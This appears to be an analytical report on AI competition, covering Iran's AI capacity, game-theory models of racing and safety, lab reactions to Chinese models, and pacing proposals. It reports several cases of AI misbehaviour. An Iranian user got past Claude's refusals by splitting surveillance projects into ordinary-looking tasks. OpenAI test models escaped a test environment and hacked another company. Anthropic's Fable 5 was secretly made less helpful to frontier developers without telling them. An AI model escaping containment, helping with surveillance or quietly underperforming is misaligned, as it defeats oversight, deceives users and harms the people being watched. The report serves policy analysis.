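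### Iran has scientists but few chips

Iran's universities produce strong AI researchers, but its government has trouble getting hardware. Iranian buyers have paid up to three times the world price for advanced chips on the grey market, according to *La IA iraní bajo las bombas*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas. The column puts the country's most powerful AI computer, Simorgh, at 0.56 petaflops. That figure probably understates its speed for AI training, because supercomputer ratings usually use higher-precision numbers than training does, but Simorgh still has very little computing power.

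In March 2025 Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform. Officials said it used open-source technology and would keep working if the country lost its connection to the outside world, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. US and Israeli attacks damaged the platform in 2026. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reported that its core software survived and that officials planned to restore its processing capacity with help from private companies.

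Iran can also buy finished systems. In 2024 its Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite from the Chinese network Jilin-1, according to UA.News' *Nvidia chips trained AI for satellite purchased by Iran*. The network's operator trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips, so a military image system evidently doesn't need a huge cluster. Nothing public shows that Iran used this model.

Chips are probably the main limit on training large models in Iran, but some security units seem to lack engineers, which national figures on scientists may not show. Anthropic reported that a provincial unit used Claude as its engineering department and built a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks.

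### The same skills for schools and for surveillance

Suppose a ministry asks an assistant to help train a speech recogniser for Bambara, a language widely spoken in Mali. Archivists could use the recogniser to transcribe oral histories, and people who can't read could use it to ask about health services. An intelligence service could use the same model to search phone calls. The training code would be almost identical for each use, so an assistant that sees only the code can't tell which one the ministry intends.

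Anthropic's Claude refused an Iranian user's explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with many requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user split malicious projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks, which Claude refused less consistently.

Anthropic could report these cases because the users were on its service. A state that runs Qwen or DeepSeek on its own machines leaves no record with an outside provider, so the public cases probably make state programs look more dependent on American assistants than they are.

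## How the size of a lead affects racing and safety in formal models

Helping a follower can also change what the leader does. If the gap between them shrinks, both may put more effort into speed and less into precautions. Economists and political scientists have studied this using game theory, in which they work out what competitors would do if each chose the best response to the others. Their models differ on whether a small lead is more dangerous than a large one, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how a race ends and what the competitors can see.

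### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

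A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them, so the team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to cut its precautions and win when:

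s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader can take precautions up to D/e without tempting the follower to undercut it. Taking fewer would add risk for no benefit, since the leader is already winning. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives s = 0.8 and a 20 percent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.1 gives s = 0.2 and an 80 percent risk. In the second case, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.1, and it can expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it lets the leader win.

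An assistant that raised only the follower's capability by 0.3 would therefore raise the risk from 20 to 80 percent. If it raised both teams' capabilities by 0.3, the risk would stay the same. If it multiplied both by 1.5, the lead would grow from 0.4 to 0.6 and the risk would fall to zero. If it raised only the follower's capability by 0.8, the follower would lead by 0.4 and the risk would again be 20 percent, because the risk in the model doesn't depend on which team is ahead.

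In this model, one unit of capability is the amount a team gives up for complete safety. Nobody has measured that amount for an AI lab, so we can't tell from the model whether a seven-month lead is closer to 0.1 or 0.4 units.

### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. The table applies their formulas to two cases.

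| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2: two teams | e = 1, µ = 2: five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 1: two teams | e = 0.5, µ = 1: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would decide the outcome. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close.

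Adding teams usually raises the risk. With public information, the average lead is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. An assistant that lets a new state program compete could therefore add risk even if the program never wins. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win.

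### Why level rivals tend to race hardest

Economists studied patent races long before anyone modelled an AI race. In the 1980s, Harris and Vickers showed that firms tend to put in the most effort when they are level, and that a firm that falls behind gets discouraged. This is because a little extra speed typically raises a lab's probability p of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

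*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a contest of this kind, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. In a two-lab version, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points when the labs are level, 1.8 points when that lab is already seven months ahead, and 1.5 points when it is a year ahead. On these numbers, closing a seven-month gap would barely change how hard the leader races.

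But Gan chose 2.5 to make the model reproduce an assumed level of research spending. If a year's head start multiplied the odds by 400, a month would be worth 12.5 points to a lab level with its rival and only 1.4 points to a lab seven months ahead. Closing the gap would then make speed about nine times as valuable to the leader. How much a follower's progress intensifies the race depends heavily on how close the market is to winner-take-all.

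Fudenberg and co-authors showed in 1983 that even a small lead can end a patent race. If a follower can only catch up step by step, it may give up because it expects the leader to always stay ahead, and the leader can then slow down. If the follower can leapfrog the leader with one breakthrough, both keep racing. An assistant that helps a follower reproduce known results mostly speeds up its step-by-step progress, while one that helps it discover something new could let it leapfrog the leader.

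Aghion and co-authors (2001) put step-by-step competition into a model of economic growth. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, so a little imitation speeds up innovation by bringing firms level more often. Too much imitation slows innovation, because firms gain less from being ahead. Distillation could either speed up or slow innovation at American labs.

None of these older models includes a disaster, so they cover how intense a race is but not how dangerous it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds one. Two firms develop a technology that gets riskier as it advances, and each decides when to stop for good. If the firms can see each other stop, the technology always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, and the ceiling depends on how much a firm gains by pulling ahead of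 an equally advanced rival. With one set of illustrative parameters, the floor is 1.9 and the ceiling is 3.5, so close competition could push the technology almost twice as far.

### Luck can reverse the result

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by replacing that rule with a probability:

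chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × score₁) / [exp(m × score₁) + exp(m × score₂)]

The parameter m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time when m is 4 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

When two teams are level, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by mx/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team gains mxes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and being less safe in those cases lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me), again with a maximum of 1. The next table gives the model's solutions for e = 0.5 when both teams know each other's capabilities.

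| Decisiveness | Risk when level | Risk with a lead of 0.1 | Risk with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| m = 20 | 80% | 75% | 34% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 80% | 20% |

When luck matters a lot, a lead makes the race slightly more dangerous. The leader takes every precaution, because cutting corners would improve its chances of winning too little to be worth the risk. The follower is slightly less careful the further behind it is, and it still wins fairly often. With m = 4 and a lead of 0.4, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.84 and wins 27 percent of the time.

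Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. Training a larger model with familiar methods seems closer to the high-decisiveness case, which would make small leads dangerous. Looking for a completely new kind of AI seems closer to the low-decisiveness case.

### Followers that are desperate but capable

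A follower may also be more dangerous than a level rival because it understands its technology less well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better.

In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful AI system it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state that knows more can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 percent risk, because it is not working at the limit of its knowledge. A desperate follower may accept the 11 percent risk. If its knowledge catches up, it can compete just as well at 1 percent, so the overall risk falls.

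A follower that is behind will deploy its inferior technology only if it minds losing a lot and the technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and the race is safer while it is behind. If it then catches up, it has a reason to deploy, and the risk rises. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where those far behind give up and those a little closer can win only by cheating.

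In this model, the danger therefore comes from a follower that is strong enough to gamble but too weak to win safely, not from a hopeless one. Help that makes a hopeless follower capable raises the risk, but further help that brings it level with the leader can lower the risk again.

### Can sharing knowledge stop a race?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another draft from the same research group, models a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries civilian nuclear technology if they don't build weapons. In the model, two states are trying to reach a transformative form of AI, and their research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the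 deal, the race starts again.

The leader becomes certain to win and no longer has to worry about accidents in the follower's laboratories. The follower gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research. Paying the follower in cash doesn't work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the follower would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

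The bargain may work only when the follower is behind by certain amounts. In Stafford and Trager's example, a follower one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing because the follower is no longer much of a threat. If ordinary AI advances are less valuable than in this example, a follower far enough behind gives up without any bargain.

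A commercial assistant spreads knowledge too, but its provider usually requires only a fee and compliance with its terms of service, so a follower can accept the help and keep racing. The help would resemble the bargain only if the provider made it conditional on the follower giving up its most dangerous work and had some way to check. Stafford and Trager find that the checking doesn't have to be perfect.

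In Gan's model, sharing research can slow a race without an agreement between labs. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the best common research pace, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. They would choose that pace on their own if every lab published every finding immediately, because none could get ahead.

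Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from someone else's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. Gan also points out that real labs publish late, keep some of their work private and have foreign rivals. An assistant that explains published methods speeds up only the last step, when other labs learn to use a finding, so the lab that made the discovery still has its head start.

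### When would a leader wait?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

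The result depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is. If this measure is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace, because racing is more profitable for both. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down at least briefly even if its rival kept racing, so constant racing can't last. Between these limits, racing and restraint are both possible, depending on what each firm expects. The limits are 0.5 and 1 when g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

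In the equilibrium with restraint, a leader that isn't too far ahead slows down or pauses to let the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader gives up less by waiting when the gap is small, so helping the follower could make a joint slowdown easier to start.

But the leader will wait only if it believes the follower will slow down once it catches up. In one example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. That small difference is enough to make the leader race.

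*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In that model, players lose so much by coming second that they deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement seems to be about whether waiting can reduce the risk. Waiting doesn't protect a player from the catastrophe if a rival will deploy anyway, but it might if the rival can see the pause and respond to it.

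### Three doubtful assumptions

In most of these models, one competitor gets a large prize for finishing first. In practice, AI companies can share a market, and customers can switch to a model that arrives later. In Gan's main case, half the industry's final value goes to the winner and the labs split the rest equally. Halving how much a head start matters in the model lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, while doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent.

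Having several survivors isn't always safer, because the losers' systems can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a case in which the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety. If neither team knows its capability and e is 0.5, both choose 25 percent less safety than they would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless they were already completely safe. This is because each team bears the full burden of its own caution, while the other gets part of the benefit.

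The models also differ on whom a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that skipped precautions bears the risk. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results hold under both assumptions.

The assumption that everyone knows who is ahead may not hold, because labs can test each other's released models but not the ones they keep to themselves. Wrong beliefs about who is ahead can be enough to start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time the US learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

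*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, finds that information makes races more dangerous, while both papers by Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency. These results are compatible. In the first paper's model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep watching each other, so a firm that slows down can hope its rival will do the same.

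Secrecy makes it harder to keep firms to a safe pace. Suppose safety knowledge improves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. By secretly working at top speed, it could gain three months' worth of full-speed progress on a rival that kept to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the time a firm can hide its progress.

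The models assume that safety measures slow development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this assumption, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Stafford and colleagues accept that some precautions also make a technology more competitive, and claim only that safety and competitiveness conflict often enough to be worth studying.

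An assistant could reduce the work that precautions take, for example by writing tests or checking a model's answers. *Racing to the Precipice* can easily be extended to this case. If complete safety requires giving up k units of capability instead of 1, the leader chooses s = D/(ke). With e = 0.5, the risk would stay at 20 percent if an assistant halved the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 but also halved k from 1 to 0.5 for both teams.

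Making a technology safer can also lead rivals to take more risks. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and each state is deciding whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build. Both can hold back if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but both always deploy it if the chance is below about 17 percent. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall risk. Gan finds a milder effect. Making every lab devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs also race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

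### When helping a follower raises or lowers the risk

The table shows what happens to the risk of disaster when help brings a follower closer to the leader.

| Situation | Effect on risk | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The more capable team can be sure of winning, and both know their positions | Rises, unless the lead stays larger than e | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Luck largely decides who wins | Falls slightly | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
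| The follower was too weak or too friendly to gamble | Rises | Stafford and colleagues |
| The follower was hostile and capable, and is now level | Falls | Stafford and colleagues |
| The follower gives up dangerous research in return | Falls, if the gap suits both sides | Stafford and Trager |
| Racing is very dangerous, and each firm can see what the other does | Can fall, if the follower then slows down | Fudenberg and Koh |

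The first row seems most relevant to today's leading labs, because they compete closely, test each other's models and mostly improve on existing methods. This is a reason to expect helping followers to add some risk, but not necessarily much. In *Racing to the Precipice* with e = 0.5, reducing the lead by 0.01 adds two percentage points of risk. The earlier estimate that Claude might add about 5 percent to a follower's research output, compared with an open model, suggests the lead would change only slightly. If the leaders use the same assistant, the lead might not shrink at all.

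Refusing to help can also make a rival more hostile. If a refusal widened the lead from 0.1 to 0.15 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk would stay at 80 percent. Lower enmity never increases the risk in Armstrong's model, and Stafford and colleagues found the same in theirs. They caution against concluding that outside countries should manage the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

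## How leading labs and governments reacted when rivals came close

Several formal models predict that a smaller gap makes leaders race harder. If so, the leading labs should have sped up after Chinese labs came close in January 2025 and July 2026. The leading labs released new models soon after both dates, but AI companies release models so often that a launch soon after a rival's isn't necessarily a reaction to it. A change of plan after the rival's release would be better evidence, as would a statement from someone in charge that the lab was reacting to the rival.

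### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics test and o1 scored 79.2 percent, while o1 led on PhD-level science questions by 75.7 percent to 71.5 percent. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. But OpenAI had already announced o1's stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, so R1 had come close only to the best model on sale.

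On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His post is the most direct evidence from either episode that a follower made a leader hurry. It is less clear which releases OpenAI brought forward. o3-mini came out on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that it would ship in about two weeks.

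The price of o3-mini is also hard to interpret. It was 63 percent lower than the price of o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that R1 was on an existing trend of the cost of a given level of ability falling roughly fourfold a year. That trend would have cut the price by about 40 percent in the four and a half months between the two releases. R1 may explain some of the rest, but one price isn't enough evidence to tell.

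Amodei also expected labs to spend what they saved on training larger models, so cheaper training would not reduce their spending. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, and must have prepared it long before.

A magazine profile saved on Readwise describes Anthropic in February, days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hurrying to keep pace with competitors who were rushing out their own models, while it closed an investment round that valued it at over $60 billion. Those competitors included American companies such as xAI, which released Grok 3 a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some safety testers days instead of months because of pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI was also competing with Google, Meta and xAI, so that pressure can't all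 be attributed to DeepSeek.

US export controls tightened and then loosened after DeepSeek released R1. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume. R1 gave supporters of stricter controls, including Amodei, a new argument. The AI Diffusion Rule wasn't a response to R1, since it came out the week before.

### Kimi K3

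Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, Beijing time, and published its weights about ten days later. K3 was three points behind the leading model on Artificial Analysis' index. It placed first for front-end coding but ninth for text on Arena, a site that ranks models, according to AFP's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026). Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

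K3 was much more expensive than R1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) cites Bank of America analysts who said this was half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but the highest yet for a Chinese model. Investors seemed to worry most about other Chinese labs. Z.ai's shares fell 30 percent and MiniMax's 16 percent during a wider fall in Asian technology stocks, according to The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot’s powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals*.

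The US government was already slowing the leading American labs before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the launch came a month after the government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn. AFP reported that the administration had also delayed OpenAI's top models because it feared they would help hackers. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wondered whether the government would now let both companies release models more often.

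OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. K3 could have moved some of these dates by a few weeks, but work on the September models had probably started well before July. AI assistance with development could also explain the fast pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

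Spending shows no clear sign of a reaction. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach, but that analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising, as it had before.

The steps that most plausibly responded to K3 were attempts to hold followers back. In September US agencies accused Moonshot of training K3 partly on Claude's answers, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the rental of chips abroad. But both steps continued earlier campaigns. Anthropic had complained about distillation since February, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company urged tighter export controls the day before K3's launch. The chip rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed.

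David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called K3 "concerning" and blamed obstacles in the United States, including opposition to new data centres, state regulation and proposals for government approval of new models.

R1 provides some evidence that a close follower speeds up leading labs' releases, mainly because Altman said it did. K3 provides much less, because by July 2026 the leaders had other reasons to hurry and several were about to ask for a slowdown.

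### Why a lead might buy time for safety

On 28 July, eleven days after K3's launch, CNN reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their reason was that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

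Amodei signed the letter, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. They didn't all agree on what to do next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and this probably won the letter more support than K3 did.

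*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and argued that companies must slow down now. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use more time to work out why and to test remedies. Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

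Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants democracies to make the lead as large as possible, through export controls and measures against distillation, so that they can use some of it to slow down.

A little arithmetic shows what a lead can buy. Let L be the lead in months, f the leader's new pace as a share of its old one, and g the follower's pace on the same scale. As long as g is larger than f, the follower catches up after L/(g − f) months. By then the slowdown has delayed the leader's progress by:

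extra time = L × (1 − f)/(g − f)

If a leader with a seven-month lead halves its pace and the follower continues at the leader's old pace (g = 1), the follower catches up in 14 months. The leader has then gained seven months of extra time, which is Amodei's limit and less than the year or two he hopes for.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they rely on American models and methods and would have fewer new ones to copy. If the follower's pace dropped to 0.75, the same lead would last 28 months and give 14 extra months. ChinaTalk also argues that each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than expected. It concludes that a slowdown would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

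Helping followers reduces the extra time a lead gives. If Claude added 5 percent to a follower's research output, as estimated earlier, and that raised the follower's pace from 0.75 to 0.79, the extra time would fall from 14 months to about 12. This assumes that 5 percent more research output means 5 percent faster progress, which could easily be wrong.

### Objections to the argument

Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump rejected it and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for the government. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already set the pace because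 no one else is at the frontier. He also suspected them of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors and lawsuits.

Sacks has a point that if the companies believe their lead is growing, they can give up some of it by slowing down without a new law. But he had said in August that mandatory testing before release would let China win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A voluntary slowdown of the same length would lose as much of the lead. Sacks could reply that a company can end a voluntary slowdown whenever China gets too close, while a queue for government testing may be hard to shorten.

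That freedom to stop also makes voluntary restraint unreliable. Amodei responded in November that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposed that a much more capable model should not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that any lead would seem large enough for the US to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that the US should get further ahead first, but none could say how far. Qian thinks their anxiety depends less on measured gaps than on impressions of China's strengths in other areas. If that is right, a bigger lead may only raise the standard for what counts as a safe lead. Widening the lead by automating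 AI research would also speed up what Amodei wants to slow.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. A larger gap could allow more time for safety work but also make the follower more hostile.

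### Has any lab spent a lead this way?

Anthropic has the best claim to have held back a model while ahead of its rivals. It planned to release Mythos in February 2026 but delayed wide access for four months while it built safeguards, Amodei said in October, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In April it gave the model only to security companies, so they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them, according to Zvi's *Claude Mythos*. Mythos was well ahead at the time, solving 77.8 percent of problems on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4.

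Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead because of the delay. Safety may not have been the only reason for waiting. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that Anthropic was also short of chips to serve customers.

Holding back a release also differs from slowing development. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity, but it could keep using Mythos internally. Delaying a release may even protect a lab's lead, because followers have to wait to train on the new model's answers. The delay gave defenders time to fix software, but it didn't necessarily give safety researchers more time before the next model.

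The second case comes closer to slowing development. In November, Amodei (2026) announced voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had meant to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could work on security and alignment first. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

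Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the top American labs usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese labs by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is modest relative to Anthropic's own speed, however. If the company now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, a year with a complete six-week halt would still bring about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. The actual halt is only partial, because small-scale research continues.

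Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The post still accepts that some of the schedule moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its stock-market debut, so the delay didn't hold up the products it was selling. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, though the stock was also joining major indexes that day.

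Anthropic has therefore given up some of a commercial lead for safeguards, and says it is now delaying development slightly for safety. It is too early to tell whether this second delay has made its next model safer. Google's four Gemini 4 releases that same autumn show how quickly another American company could take advantage of a delay.

### What close followers are good for

A follower that keeps up also gives customers a cheaper option. AP reported that developers around the world use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because it performs almost as well as the best American models and costs less. Companies that can switch to such a model depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, which Sacks calls a duopoly.

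This matters more if new rules favour the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, which would spare small start-ups. But a follower would come under the law just as it became a serious rival, and this would hold it back unless the leaders' rules were cheap to meet.

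Downloadable models are also easier to study, because anyone with enough chips can examine K3's weights, retrain it or test how it fails without asking Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

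The same openness means that a mistaken release can't be undone. The US government could have Fable and Mythos withdrawn within days, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei says he worries less about losing business to distillation than about models that copy Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

Keeping Chinese labs further behind might not slow the leading labs much, because they already race each other. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic's release dates depend little on whether Moonshot is six or seven months behind. China's lag matters more to a slowdown imposed by law, since Congress could make every American lab wait but has no such power over Moonshot. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump's answer to Amodei in September was that "whoever wins AI wins".

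## Anthropic's limits on help with frontier model development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people building the most advanced language models, without notifying them. After an outcry, Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day but kept the limit. By autumn, it had similar limits on several models.

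### How the hidden limit worked

Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* before Anthropic rewrote it. Anthropic gave three examples of the work it wanted to restrict: pretraining pipelines, the software that spreads a training run over many chips, and AI chip design.

Fable 5 used automated checks called classifiers to spot risky requests. If a classifier detected work related to cyberattacks or dangerous biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. If the request concerned frontier model development, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic's software first made it less effective.

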